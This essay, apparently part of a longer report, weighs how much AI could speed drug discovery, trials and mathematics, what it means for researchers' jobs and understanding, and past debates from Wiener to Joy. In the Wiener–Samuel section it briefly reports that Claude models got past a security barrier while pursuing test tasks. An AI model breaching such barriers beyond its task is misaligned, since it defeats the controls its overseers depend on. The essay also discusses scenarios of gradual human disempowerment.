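The share p can also grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models research on AI itself, separates how fast AI does the tasks it can do from how many tasks it can do. In that model, people's share of the work keeps shrinking as technology improves but never reaches zero. Once AI is fast, expanding the range of tasks it can do helps much more than making it faster. With p at 90% and s at 100, doubling the machines' speed raises the total speedup from 9.2 to only 9.6, while halving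 the share of work they can't do raises it to nearly 17.

Researchers can also use faster tools to start more projects, as the computer scientist John Gustafson argued in reply to Amdahl. Suppose AI cuts a ten-year project to seven years and also lets laboratories run ten times as many projects. From the eighth year on, results arrive at ten times the old rate. This works only if there are enough laboratories and patients, and if the projects don't depend on one another. A chain of five discoveries, each dependent on the last, would still take 35 years.

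### From a molecule to a medicine

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, is a good test of the formula because AI helped so much at the start. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, reported going from initial discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, which Hebenstreit and colleagues say usually takes five to six years or more. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage kind that regulators rely on when deciding on approval. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

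Clinical trials now take an average of nearly 7.5 years, according to OpenAI. With five and a half years of discovery, the total is 13 years, ignoring the laboratory and animal tests in between. Cutting discovery to 18 months would make that stage nearly four times as fast, but the total would still be nine years, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast. If discovery took no time, the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast.

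Four years is still a long time for someone whose lungs are failing. But most of the remaining delay comes from trials, so people who disagree about how quickly AI could cure diseases mostly disagree about trials and experiments.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

In his well-known essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, chooses experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, rather than just a tool for analysing data. It would therefore produce much of the missing data itself.

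Amodei estimates that about one major advance a year drives more than half of progress in biology. These advances are often tools for measuring or altering living things, and he thinks AI could find them ten times as often. The same few people tend to make such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many advances don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. But Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to be repeated and each repetition takes time.

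CRISPR is a convincing example of a delay that more good thinkers could have shortened, but it was chosen with hindsight. Biologists know thousands of odd facts about bacteria and need experiments to find out which are useful. Even if major discoveries came ten times as often, progress would be only 5.5 times as fast if they account for half of it and everything else continues as before. Amodei expects everything else to speed up as a consequence, but that includes the slow work of turning discoveries into treatments.

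MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader forecast, for technology as a whole. They start from a standard economic model in which

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 / A^2.4

where S is total research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that 100 times the effort yields only about 30 times the speed. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects the fact that people find the easy ideas first. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold while technology advanced at much the same pace.

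Making progress ten times as fast first requires about 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then keep growing as the easy ideas run out. It normally grows by about 4% a year, so at ten times the pace it must grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over a decade. By the end of that decade, research effort must therefore be about 600 times its original level. Once AI matches human researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its research effort to grow roughly ten-million-fold over the following decade, even if developers can no longer scale up training.

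That leaves a very large margin, and they use some of it to account for experiments. They treat research effort as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment. If the physical part doesn't grow, the initial increase in thinking has to be nearly four times larger. Even with a generous allowance for this, the required increase is only 10,000-fold.

But this blend assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. Each doubling of thinking raises effective research effort by about 62%, no matter how scarce the equipment is, whereas in the bottleneck formula no amount of thinking shortens the slow part. The blend seems right for fields where researchers can design better experiments or get more out of old data, but wrong for a trial that has to last five years. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which researchers gradually run out of useful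 work to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before the easy ideas run out, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

They also reply that the slowest field doesn't set the pace for all the others. Technology could advance by a century in a decade without any progress in medicine, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced enough. That supports their forecast, but progress of that kind would not help people waiting for a treatment.

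### Data, money and cancer

The physician Emilia Javorsky (2026) answers Amodei most directly in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She argues that the main constraints on curing cancer are data, experiments and incentives, so more intelligence would achieve much less than the AI companies promise. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and she lost her father to oesophageal cancer.

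She points out that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s but, by some estimates, 73 days by 2020. Yet the five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was 20% when her father fell ill and 21.9% fourteen years later. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip.

This is only moderately good evidence against Amodei. Findings that nobody has time to read could equally be a reason to want machines that can read them. Oesophageal cancer is also an unusually discouraging example. The US death rate from all cancers has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, although much of that is due to less smoking and earlier detection. The surplus of scientists is a better argument. If trained people are already waiting for laboratory space, a million virtual biologists would make the wait longer.

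The shortage of data is an even clearer limit. Cancer researchers have no data bank comparable to the collection of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and cancer is more than 200 diseases. Transformer explains that biologists have to kill a cell to measure what is in it, so they can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Old experiments are of limited help because researchers often recorded them in paper notebooks and left out details that nobody then thought important. Robots could run new experiments, but Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, says they still struggle with biology. Robots that can hold a wriggling mouse pup may be years or decades away.

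*AI vs Cancer*, a summary of Javorsky's essay, goes further and argues that biological truth "can only be measured", because simulating one human being for a week would take the age of the universe, even with processors covering the Earth. But prediction doesn't always require full simulation. AlphaFold learned shortcuts from examples, so it can predict a protein's shape without simulating every atom as the protein folds. A model of a tumour might do the same, but someone would still have to make the measurements it learned from.

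Javorsky's comparison of spending has attracted more attention. She compares the $540 billion that investors were expected to spend in 2026 on building superintelligence with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute, which is 1.3% as much. This exaggerates the contrast. The AI money comes from private markets and pays for data centres with many other uses, such as writing code and answering customers' complaints. The institute is a single public agency, and its budget leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer. Investors who abandoned AI would also not necessarily put their money into cancer research. Still, the comparison casts doubt on the claim that the main purpose of the spending is to cure cancer. If it were, it would be odd to put so little of the money into the experiments and patient data that cancer researchers say they lack.

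AI already helps where good data exist. Demsas cites the MASAI trial, in which software that analyses mammograms helped reduce interval cancers (those found between screening appointments) by 12%. Javorsky welcomes specialised tools of this kind.

### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei replies to the sceptics that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a drug adds a few months of life, doctors need thousands of patients to distinguish the benefit from chance. Approval is faster when a treatment works very well, and regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that simulation could soon replace some slow steps, such as safety tests in several animal species. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept simulation.

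Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that he confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict how well osteoporosis drugs work in humans unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. If better candidates were enough, companies would be rushing to develop these drugs, but only two are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

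A rough calculation shows that both are partly right. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 10,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents 30% of those fractures, but only about 700 if the drug prevents 90%. A much better drug would therefore make the trial much smaller and cheaper, as Amodei expects, and that could bring back the investors Teslo describes. But the smaller trial would still take three years, because it takes that long for 3% of untreated patients to break a bone. It would also be worse at finding rare harms. If the drug seriously injured one patient in a thousand, a trial that gave it to 350 people would have only about a 30% chance of seeing a single case.

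To shorten the wait, researchers need a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. AI can help find such signs, but confirming them takes data from human trials. Teslo reports that the effort to qualify bone density took 12 years, mainly because rival companies held the data and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. Simulated trials also need to be checked against human data. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should test models against what happened to real patients, "not merely against other models".

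The strongest reply to the sceptics is that AI could lead to more medicines without making any single trial faster. Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If AI raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines. Smaller trials would then let companies run more of them with the same money and patients. AI could also ease many of the other constraints by doing or helping with work such as recruiting patients and preparing applications to regulators. Teslo thinks such help is marginal without legal reform, but a run of drugs that plainly worked would put great pressure on governments to change the law.

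This makes a large increase in new treatments believable. Curing most cancers within ten years is much less believable, because a cure would probably take several rounds of learning from patients, with each round depending on the last. Researchers could complete ten rounds in a decade if each took one year, as Amodei suggests it could, but only two if each took five years.

The cancer researcher Trey Ideker takes a position between the two camps. He told Fortune (2025) that AI would be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. For tumours that no existing drug can treat, doctors would need to design new drugs for individual patients in real time, and he would bet against that by 2030. He wants policymakers to connect new supercomputers to hospital data, which would address Javorsky's complaint.

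Even a finished cure doesn't reach everyone. Antiviral drugs cure hepatitis C in about 95% of the people who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment, according to sources that Demsas lists. This is a counterexample to Amodei's belief that new medicines generally get used once they exist.

Pierson, whose essay appeared in The Atlantic in June 2026, writes as both a researcher and a likely patient. Her mother, who carries the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Amodei forecasts that cancer deaths could fall by 95%, but Pierson writes that she is "rooting for delays". She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and one of her students had recently made a medical discovery with its help. She would cheer for more powerful systems if a cure were the only consequence of building them.

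Her willingness to wait is little evidence of how soon a cure could come, and other patients may reasonably choose differently, especially those who are dying. But it is evidence against the suggestion that only healthy people are in a position to be cautious. She has also seen a version of the problem she fears. Days after Anthropic limited its Fable 5 model's answers about biology, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company shut it down entirely, so for a while cancer researchers could not use it.

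## What happens when researchers are the people replaced

In research, the scientific gain from AI and the replacement of people can be the same event, whereas in medicine patients get the benefit and other people may lose their jobs. On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They say the main ideas came from an AI model.

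A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cheapest way to cable a group of towns together. A linear-time method finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices. They also had a nearly linear one without randomness, slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could store. The new paper removes that factor.

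The new algorithm probably won't make anyone's cables cheaper. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved was as fast as any non-random method could be, although they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, their method already ran in linear time. The gain is then almost entirely in what people know, so it matters a good deal whether they understand it.

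Khanna, Putterman and Song write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

Such help is now ordinary. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), posted on 25 November, Aaronson mentions Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof of QIP(2) = PSPACE, a result about how much a quantum computer can prove in an exchange of two messages. As recently as 2025, it would have been one of the year's top results in the field, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened, and the use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow". In September 2025, he had thought that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025).

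People sometimes have more left to do. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) is about packing separate trees into one network. The researchers had a proof that gave slightly fewer trees than they wanted, and GPT-6 Astra suggested a way to get the full number. They examined its approach and then built a proof with a substantially different structure.

Researchers could lose their jobs, the next generation of researchers could lose its training, and people in general could lose their understanding of what science has found. The evidence for each of these risks is different.

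### Jobs and careers

Universities hire mathematicians largely based on their papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. A list of theorems is then much weaker evidence of a mathematician's ability, and a department that wants more theorems can buy computing time instead of hiring.

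In September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two days later, Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI company, spoke to about 150 people at Berkeley. He told the students that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The audience was angry. Ono's company sells the technology he was describing, but people with nothing to sell were saying similar things. Aaronson, for example, wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to.

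Etingof and Gerovitch, who both teach at MIT, are more hopeful. They expect continued demand for people who teach, interpret results and apply mathematics, and they point out that some posts are paid for by endowments that generally cannot be spent on anything else. These reasons better explain why existing posts will survive than why universities would create as many new ones. They also want departments to judge candidates by talks, discussion and oral examination instead of relying on papers.

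The best measurements come from the natural sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

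Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), 31% fewer than the 2.89 in other teams. They had only 11% fewer established scientists. As with the translators, total employment depends on how much more work gets done. Laboratories would have to write about 45% more papers to offer as many junior places as before. Junior scientists who used AI themselves were expected to become project leaders sooner, in 7.33 years compared with 8.70 for the others.

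None of this proves that anyone lost a job because of AI. Some kinds of research suit both small teams and AI, and most of the AI in the study was far simpler than today's agents. Studies of employment across the whole economy can't settle the question either, because research scientists are too few to affect the totals.

### Training the next experts

People become experts partly by doing work that an expert could do faster. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists mostly ran experiments and analysed data, and took on more of the thinking as their careers advanced, based on what scientists reported contributing to papers. Data analysis is one of the first things a laboratory would hand to a model. A professor who does this saves money immediately, but the result years later is a shortage of people who can tell when an analysis has gone wrong. No single laboratory has much reason to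 prevent that shortage, since the students it trains usually leave to work elsewhere.

Students may also decide not to enter the field. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Enrolment in the field at four-year colleges had already fallen by 7.7% in autumn 2025, so their programmes lost nearly a fifth of their students in two years.

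AI is the obvious suspect, but the Clearinghouse gives no cause and there are several others:

- **Fewer foreign students.** Alonso (2026), in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, reports a 15% drop among international graduate students.
- **Money.** The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI.
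- **The end of a boom.** At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, according to MarketWatch (2026), the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555. That is still nearly twice the 2015 figure.

Visas and graduate loans can't explain much of the fall at two-year colleges, which have few foreign students and no graduate students. The remaining explanations are the job market and the end of the boom. Students may be avoiding the subject because technology companies are hiring fewer beginners, and AI is only one possible reason for that. They may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do, in which case forecasts alone could shrink a profession.

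But other sciences are losing students too. The number of new full-time graduate students in US science, engineering and health programmes fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, as Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. Most computer science students never planned to become researchers, and doctoral enrolment across all subjects fell by only 0.5% in autumn 2026. The enrolment figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is already depriving science of future experts.

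### Results that nobody understands

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can find even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do. Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as Aaronson had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that, as far as he could tell, humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

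He also quotes messages Moshkovitz sent him while trying to read this one. The proof relied on a strange new recursive construction, many of the citations were irrelevant, and she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. When she asked Astra for one of the key claims, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

Length makes the problem worse. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as four pages of text and 17 million lines of formal code. Someone who read one line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish. Mathematicians can trust the code without reading it because a proof checker has verified it. This removes their usual reason for reading a proof closely, and close reading is how they have always learned one another's methods.

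Many mathematicians consider the loss of human understanding the most serious one. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the late Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On that view, a machine's true theorems are not enough until people can follow them. Understanding also has practical value, because people who know why a result holds can tell when it will stop holding and can apply the idea to other problems.

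The loss may be temporary. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that people who had trouble understanding a machine's proof would try to prove the theorem themselves and might find a new proof. Something like this happened when researchers posted simpler arguments within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Khanna, Putterman and Song did the same before publishing. Even Moshkovitz wrote, amid her complaints, that there was a lot to learn from "the aliens".

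However, simplifying a proof takes skilled people and time, and 372 results arrived in one day. Mathematicians will probably study the famous ones and leave most of the others unread. An AI model could write the explanations, but somebody has to want to study them. If fewer people train as mathematicians because machines prove the theorems, fewer people will understand the mathematics.

### More papers on fewer topics

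AI may also change what scientists study. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers, taken together, covered a narrower range of topics.

To measure this, the researchers used a language model that represents each paper as a point in 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers and measured how widely each sample spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers work on topics close to a popular result without building on each other's work.

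The availability of data explained more of the pattern than funding or a topic's original importance, which explained almost none of it. Scientists whose tools need data choose topics where data are available, so questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which records are scarce, may get less attention.

The productivity figures may overstate the effect of new tools, because ambitious scientists at rich universities may be quicker to adopt them and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used the tools, but say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

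The narrowing is also small, and it is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a measured shrinkage of science. With AI in under 1% of papers, science as a whole could hardly have narrowed much unless AI work pushed out other work. A language model may also rate papers as similar because they all mention neural networks, even when their subjects differ. The study is good evidence that AI has so far drawn scientists towards questions with plenty of data. It can't show whether general-purpose agents will do the same, and it leaves out mathematics and computer science.

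### Does it matter who finds the answer?

Scientists disagreed about AI's role in research before it could do much of their work. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (PNAS, 2025), Binz and colleagues invited four groups to debate the question. Schulz and colleagues held that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator, who also makes mistakes. Bender and colleagues replied that people often misuse and overhype these models, and that scientists should prefer specialised tools they can inspect. Marelli and colleagues wanted researchers to disclose what the model had contributed. Botvinick and Gershman argued that people should remain responsible for deciding the direction of science.

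The autumn proofs support Schulz's group on ability, since no specialised tool of the kind Bender's group prefers has matched them. But the comparison with a collaborator is flawed, because a human collaborator learns from the project and may train others, so the work produces an expert as well as a paper. The statement by Khanna, Putterman and Song is close to what Marelli's group asked for, and without it outsiders wouldn't know how little of the thinking the three did themselves.

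Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), worry less about who does the research than about whether it leads to progress. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while by several measures progress has stayed flat or slowed. If the bottleneck is people's capacity to absorb and test new ideas, a tool for writing more papers would do little to speed progress. Better prediction can even keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers who believed that everything circles the Earth kept their forecasts accurate by adding more circles to their models, and with AI they might have done so for longer.

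They also have evidence of errors from a 2023 study, which listed 294 papers in 17 fields affected by leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Their argument is strongest in fields like these, where checking is slow and careless work can survive for years. It is weaker in mathematics, where AI has settled old questions and not just added papers, but checking is a bottleneck there too, with 372 proofs waiting for readers.

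One counterargument is that results matter more than who finds them. Ono told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that he had asked himself whether he would do more for science by writing another 20 papers for a few specialists or by helping to build AI. The argument is strong in medicine. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and few patients would have preferred to wait for an explanation. Society pays researchers to produce knowledge and treatments, and it would be wrong to leave people ill to preserve biologists' work.

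The reply is weaker where understanding is the only benefit, as it may be with the spanning tree result. It also depends on the results being right and the questions being worth asking.

### Are experts still needed?

An expert recently caught errors in a physics paper. On 25 November a Stanford physicist claimed, in a paper crediting GPT-6 Astra, to have a quantum theory of gravity, and the heads of OpenAI shared the paper widely. The next day the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it didn't come close to such a theory. The paper used an approach that had stalled in the 1980s, and it sidestepped, assumed away or left out the problems that had stalled that approach. Lean could not have caught this, because a proof checker cannot test whether a theory's assumptions describe the universe.

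The case for needing experts to choose the questions is less clear. People posed the problems behind the autumn's best-known proofs, often decades earlier, but that may only be because AI companies chose famous problems. Astra's suggestion about the packed trees was already a small step towards choosing the question. Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians will still be needed to set priorities, but they concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

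Part of that choice depends on what people value. A machine could become better than researchers at working out which experiment is most likely to reveal how a tumour spreads, but that skill wouldn't give it a better claim to decide whether to study that tumour or malaria first.

The technical part can be tested. Journals could give a mixture of sound and secretly flawed papers to AI reviewers alone and to AI reviewers working with experts. If the experts stopped adding anything in field after field, they would no longer be needed to catch such errors. This is roughly what happened in chess, where teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, until the people no longer helped. Funders could let AI choose some of the projects they support and people choose the rest, then compare how much the results are used ten years later.

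Nobody should rely on impressions instead, whether they make AI seem more or less capable. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Within three months, that claim was very hard to defend.

Until such tests exist, training too few experts seems a worse mistake than training too many. A student who started university in autumn 2026 would finish a doctorate in about 2035, so a country that stopped training experts and then found that it needed them would wait roughly a decade for replacements. It would also have fewer people able to notice the need. If a country trained too many, some able people would have to look for other work. Mathematicians with doctorates have usually found other work easily, but that was when machines couldn't do most of it.

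## Whether fear of replacement is a distraction from science

Scientists have called the fear of thinking machines a distraction for almost as long as computers have existed. Most of the arguments still used today come from three disputes: Norbert Wiener against Arthur Samuel in 1960, Joseph Weizenbaum against John McCarthy in 1976, and Bill Joy against several critics in 2000. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy had each helped to build the technology that worried them, so these were not disputes between scientists and opponents of science.

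A concern is a distraction only if it is improbable, or if attending to it crowds out something better. How improbable it has to be depends on the stakes and on how much time and money the attention takes. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls that physicists preparing the first atomic test worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Yet the check took a few people a little time, and it would be odd to call it a distraction from their real work. Crowding out needs evidence too, because people can worry about two things at once. Attention to the concern has to take money, time or talent from something more valuable.

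### Wiener and the man who taught a machine checkers

Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he attacked the assumption that people can always control a machine because they made it (Wiener, 1960). His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. It used records of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to things such as lost pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

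Wiener's main worry was that a machine might work so fast that people would understand what it was doing only after it had finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. A factory owner who programmed his plant to make as many bottles as possible could go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener applied the same reasoning to science, arguing that a researcher sees only a small part of a process in which fifty years are like a day, so he can't simply assume that using new powers sooner is better.

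The man the program had beaten, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

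The trouble starts with those subsidiary intentions, which can include getting past a security barrier. Claude models did this in the summer of 2026 while pursuing tasks that testers had given them. Samuel's description fits those incidents very well, but that does not reassure the owners of the computers.

His other claim is true only in the sense that everything a program produces has a cause in its code and data. That doesn't mean anyone knew the result beforehand; Samuel, for example, had not put in the moves that defeated him.

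Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified". Samuel had a good case on jobs. Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Many people at the time expected mass unemployment, but the number of Americans in work roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000.

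But Samuel also points out that Wiener was too complacent in 1952, when he thought computers would always be severely limited because their parts took up so much more space than the brain's. Samuel says that Wiener mistook the difficult for the impossible, and that computers came to be used mainly for storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond them.

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* treats Wiener as an early example of a recurring panic that keeps proving false. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts a date on disaster, but a weaker reason to dismiss Wiener's 1960 argument, because he gave no date and said the danger would grow as machines became more capable.

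### A machine that cures people

Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argued that there are things computers ought not to do. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* summarizes the book as also arguing that there are "certain kinds of research that ought not to be done". McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book.

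McCarthy took Weizenbaum's book to claim that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) rejects that reading. Weizenbaum had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could reach. He argued that this intelligence would remain alien to human intelligence in some matters, because a computer doesn't grow up and live as a person does.

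McCarthy and Weizenbaum's real disagreement was about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that treated patients if it cured them. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cured" people, and feared that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as an object. This is a conflict between a medical gain and the replacement of people, and better forecasts of computer power couldn't have settled it. But researchers could partly test Weizenbaum's fear by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment. He also says little about patients who would otherwise have no therapist.

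Weizenbaum was more accurate about surveillance, predicting that governments would use speech recognition for snooping. He noted that the US National Security Agency already used computers to sort messages leaving the country, and thought only technical limits had kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe agency software that turned calls into searchable text.

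The quarrel itself hindered discussion of these issues. McCarthy attributed the book's views to "new left" politics, Weizenbaum compared that to calling someone a "commie", and McCarthy answered with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). Ben Kuipers, a young researcher at MIT, wrote to McCarthy that Weizenbaum had important concerns but had obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". In the rest of *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers tried to rescue the good points.

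### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots, and the conversation alarmed him. His essay in *Wired* magazine argues roughly as follows:

1. **Computers will become powerful enough.** By 2030 they will probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is enough for intelligent robots.
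2. **The new technologies can copy themselves.** A bomb explodes once, but one robot, engineered germ or molecule-sized machine can become many.
3. **Small groups can use them.** Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. Here knowledge alone will do.
4. **Nobody will stop by default.** Companies will pursue the profits through a series of steps that each look sensible. Many of the products will be good, including treatments for most diseases. Physicists went on building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, although fear of a German bomb had driven the project.
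5. **Defences won't work.** An artificial immune system for the planet might itself attack living things, and escaping into space would leave most people behind.
6. **That leaves relinquishment.** People should limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy found his account of replacement in Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in a book, and in the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kaczynski imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Moravec thought that competing robot industries would push the price of energy and space beyond what people could pay, though taxes might support people for a long while. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment has much the same structure.

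Joy's argument is weakest in the move from the fifth step to the sixth. He rules out two grand alternatives and concludes that only relinquishment is left, but hardly considers more modest ones, such as licensing particular experiments or going more slowly. He also treats three very different technologies as a single problem.

Some of Joy's forecasts have held up better than others. A personal computer in 2000 could do about 10⁹ operations a second, so the millionfold increase he predicted would bring that to 10¹⁵. A single AI chip reached that speed in the early 2020s, several years ahead of his date, although such a chip costs as much as a car and does less precise arithmetic. In biology, researchers led by Eckard Wimmer built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002, but nobody has released an engineered plague of the kind Joy feared. He also thought a breakthrough to molecular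 machines that can build almost anything was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened.

### Is the danger too remote?

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought Joy was confusing what people can imagine with what is likely. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he argued that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, since "if you move your arms faster you won't get brighter". He saw no emerging technology that would lead to intelligent machines. He concluded that researchers should carry on and wait to see whether anything more than imagination supported the fear.

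John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid agreed that worries about robots were premature. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They wrote that robots couldn't learn in any significant way and that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from matching a five-year-old's learning, language and common sense.

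*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* is a debate about whether intelligent machines are coming. Kurzweil believed they were. He said that people imagine the future by extending the current rate of change, although the rate itself keeps rising, and he pointed to software that had recently let him converse with a German speaker. Dertouzos replied that these systems worked only on narrow topics, such as the weather or booking flights, and that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would ever be achieved.

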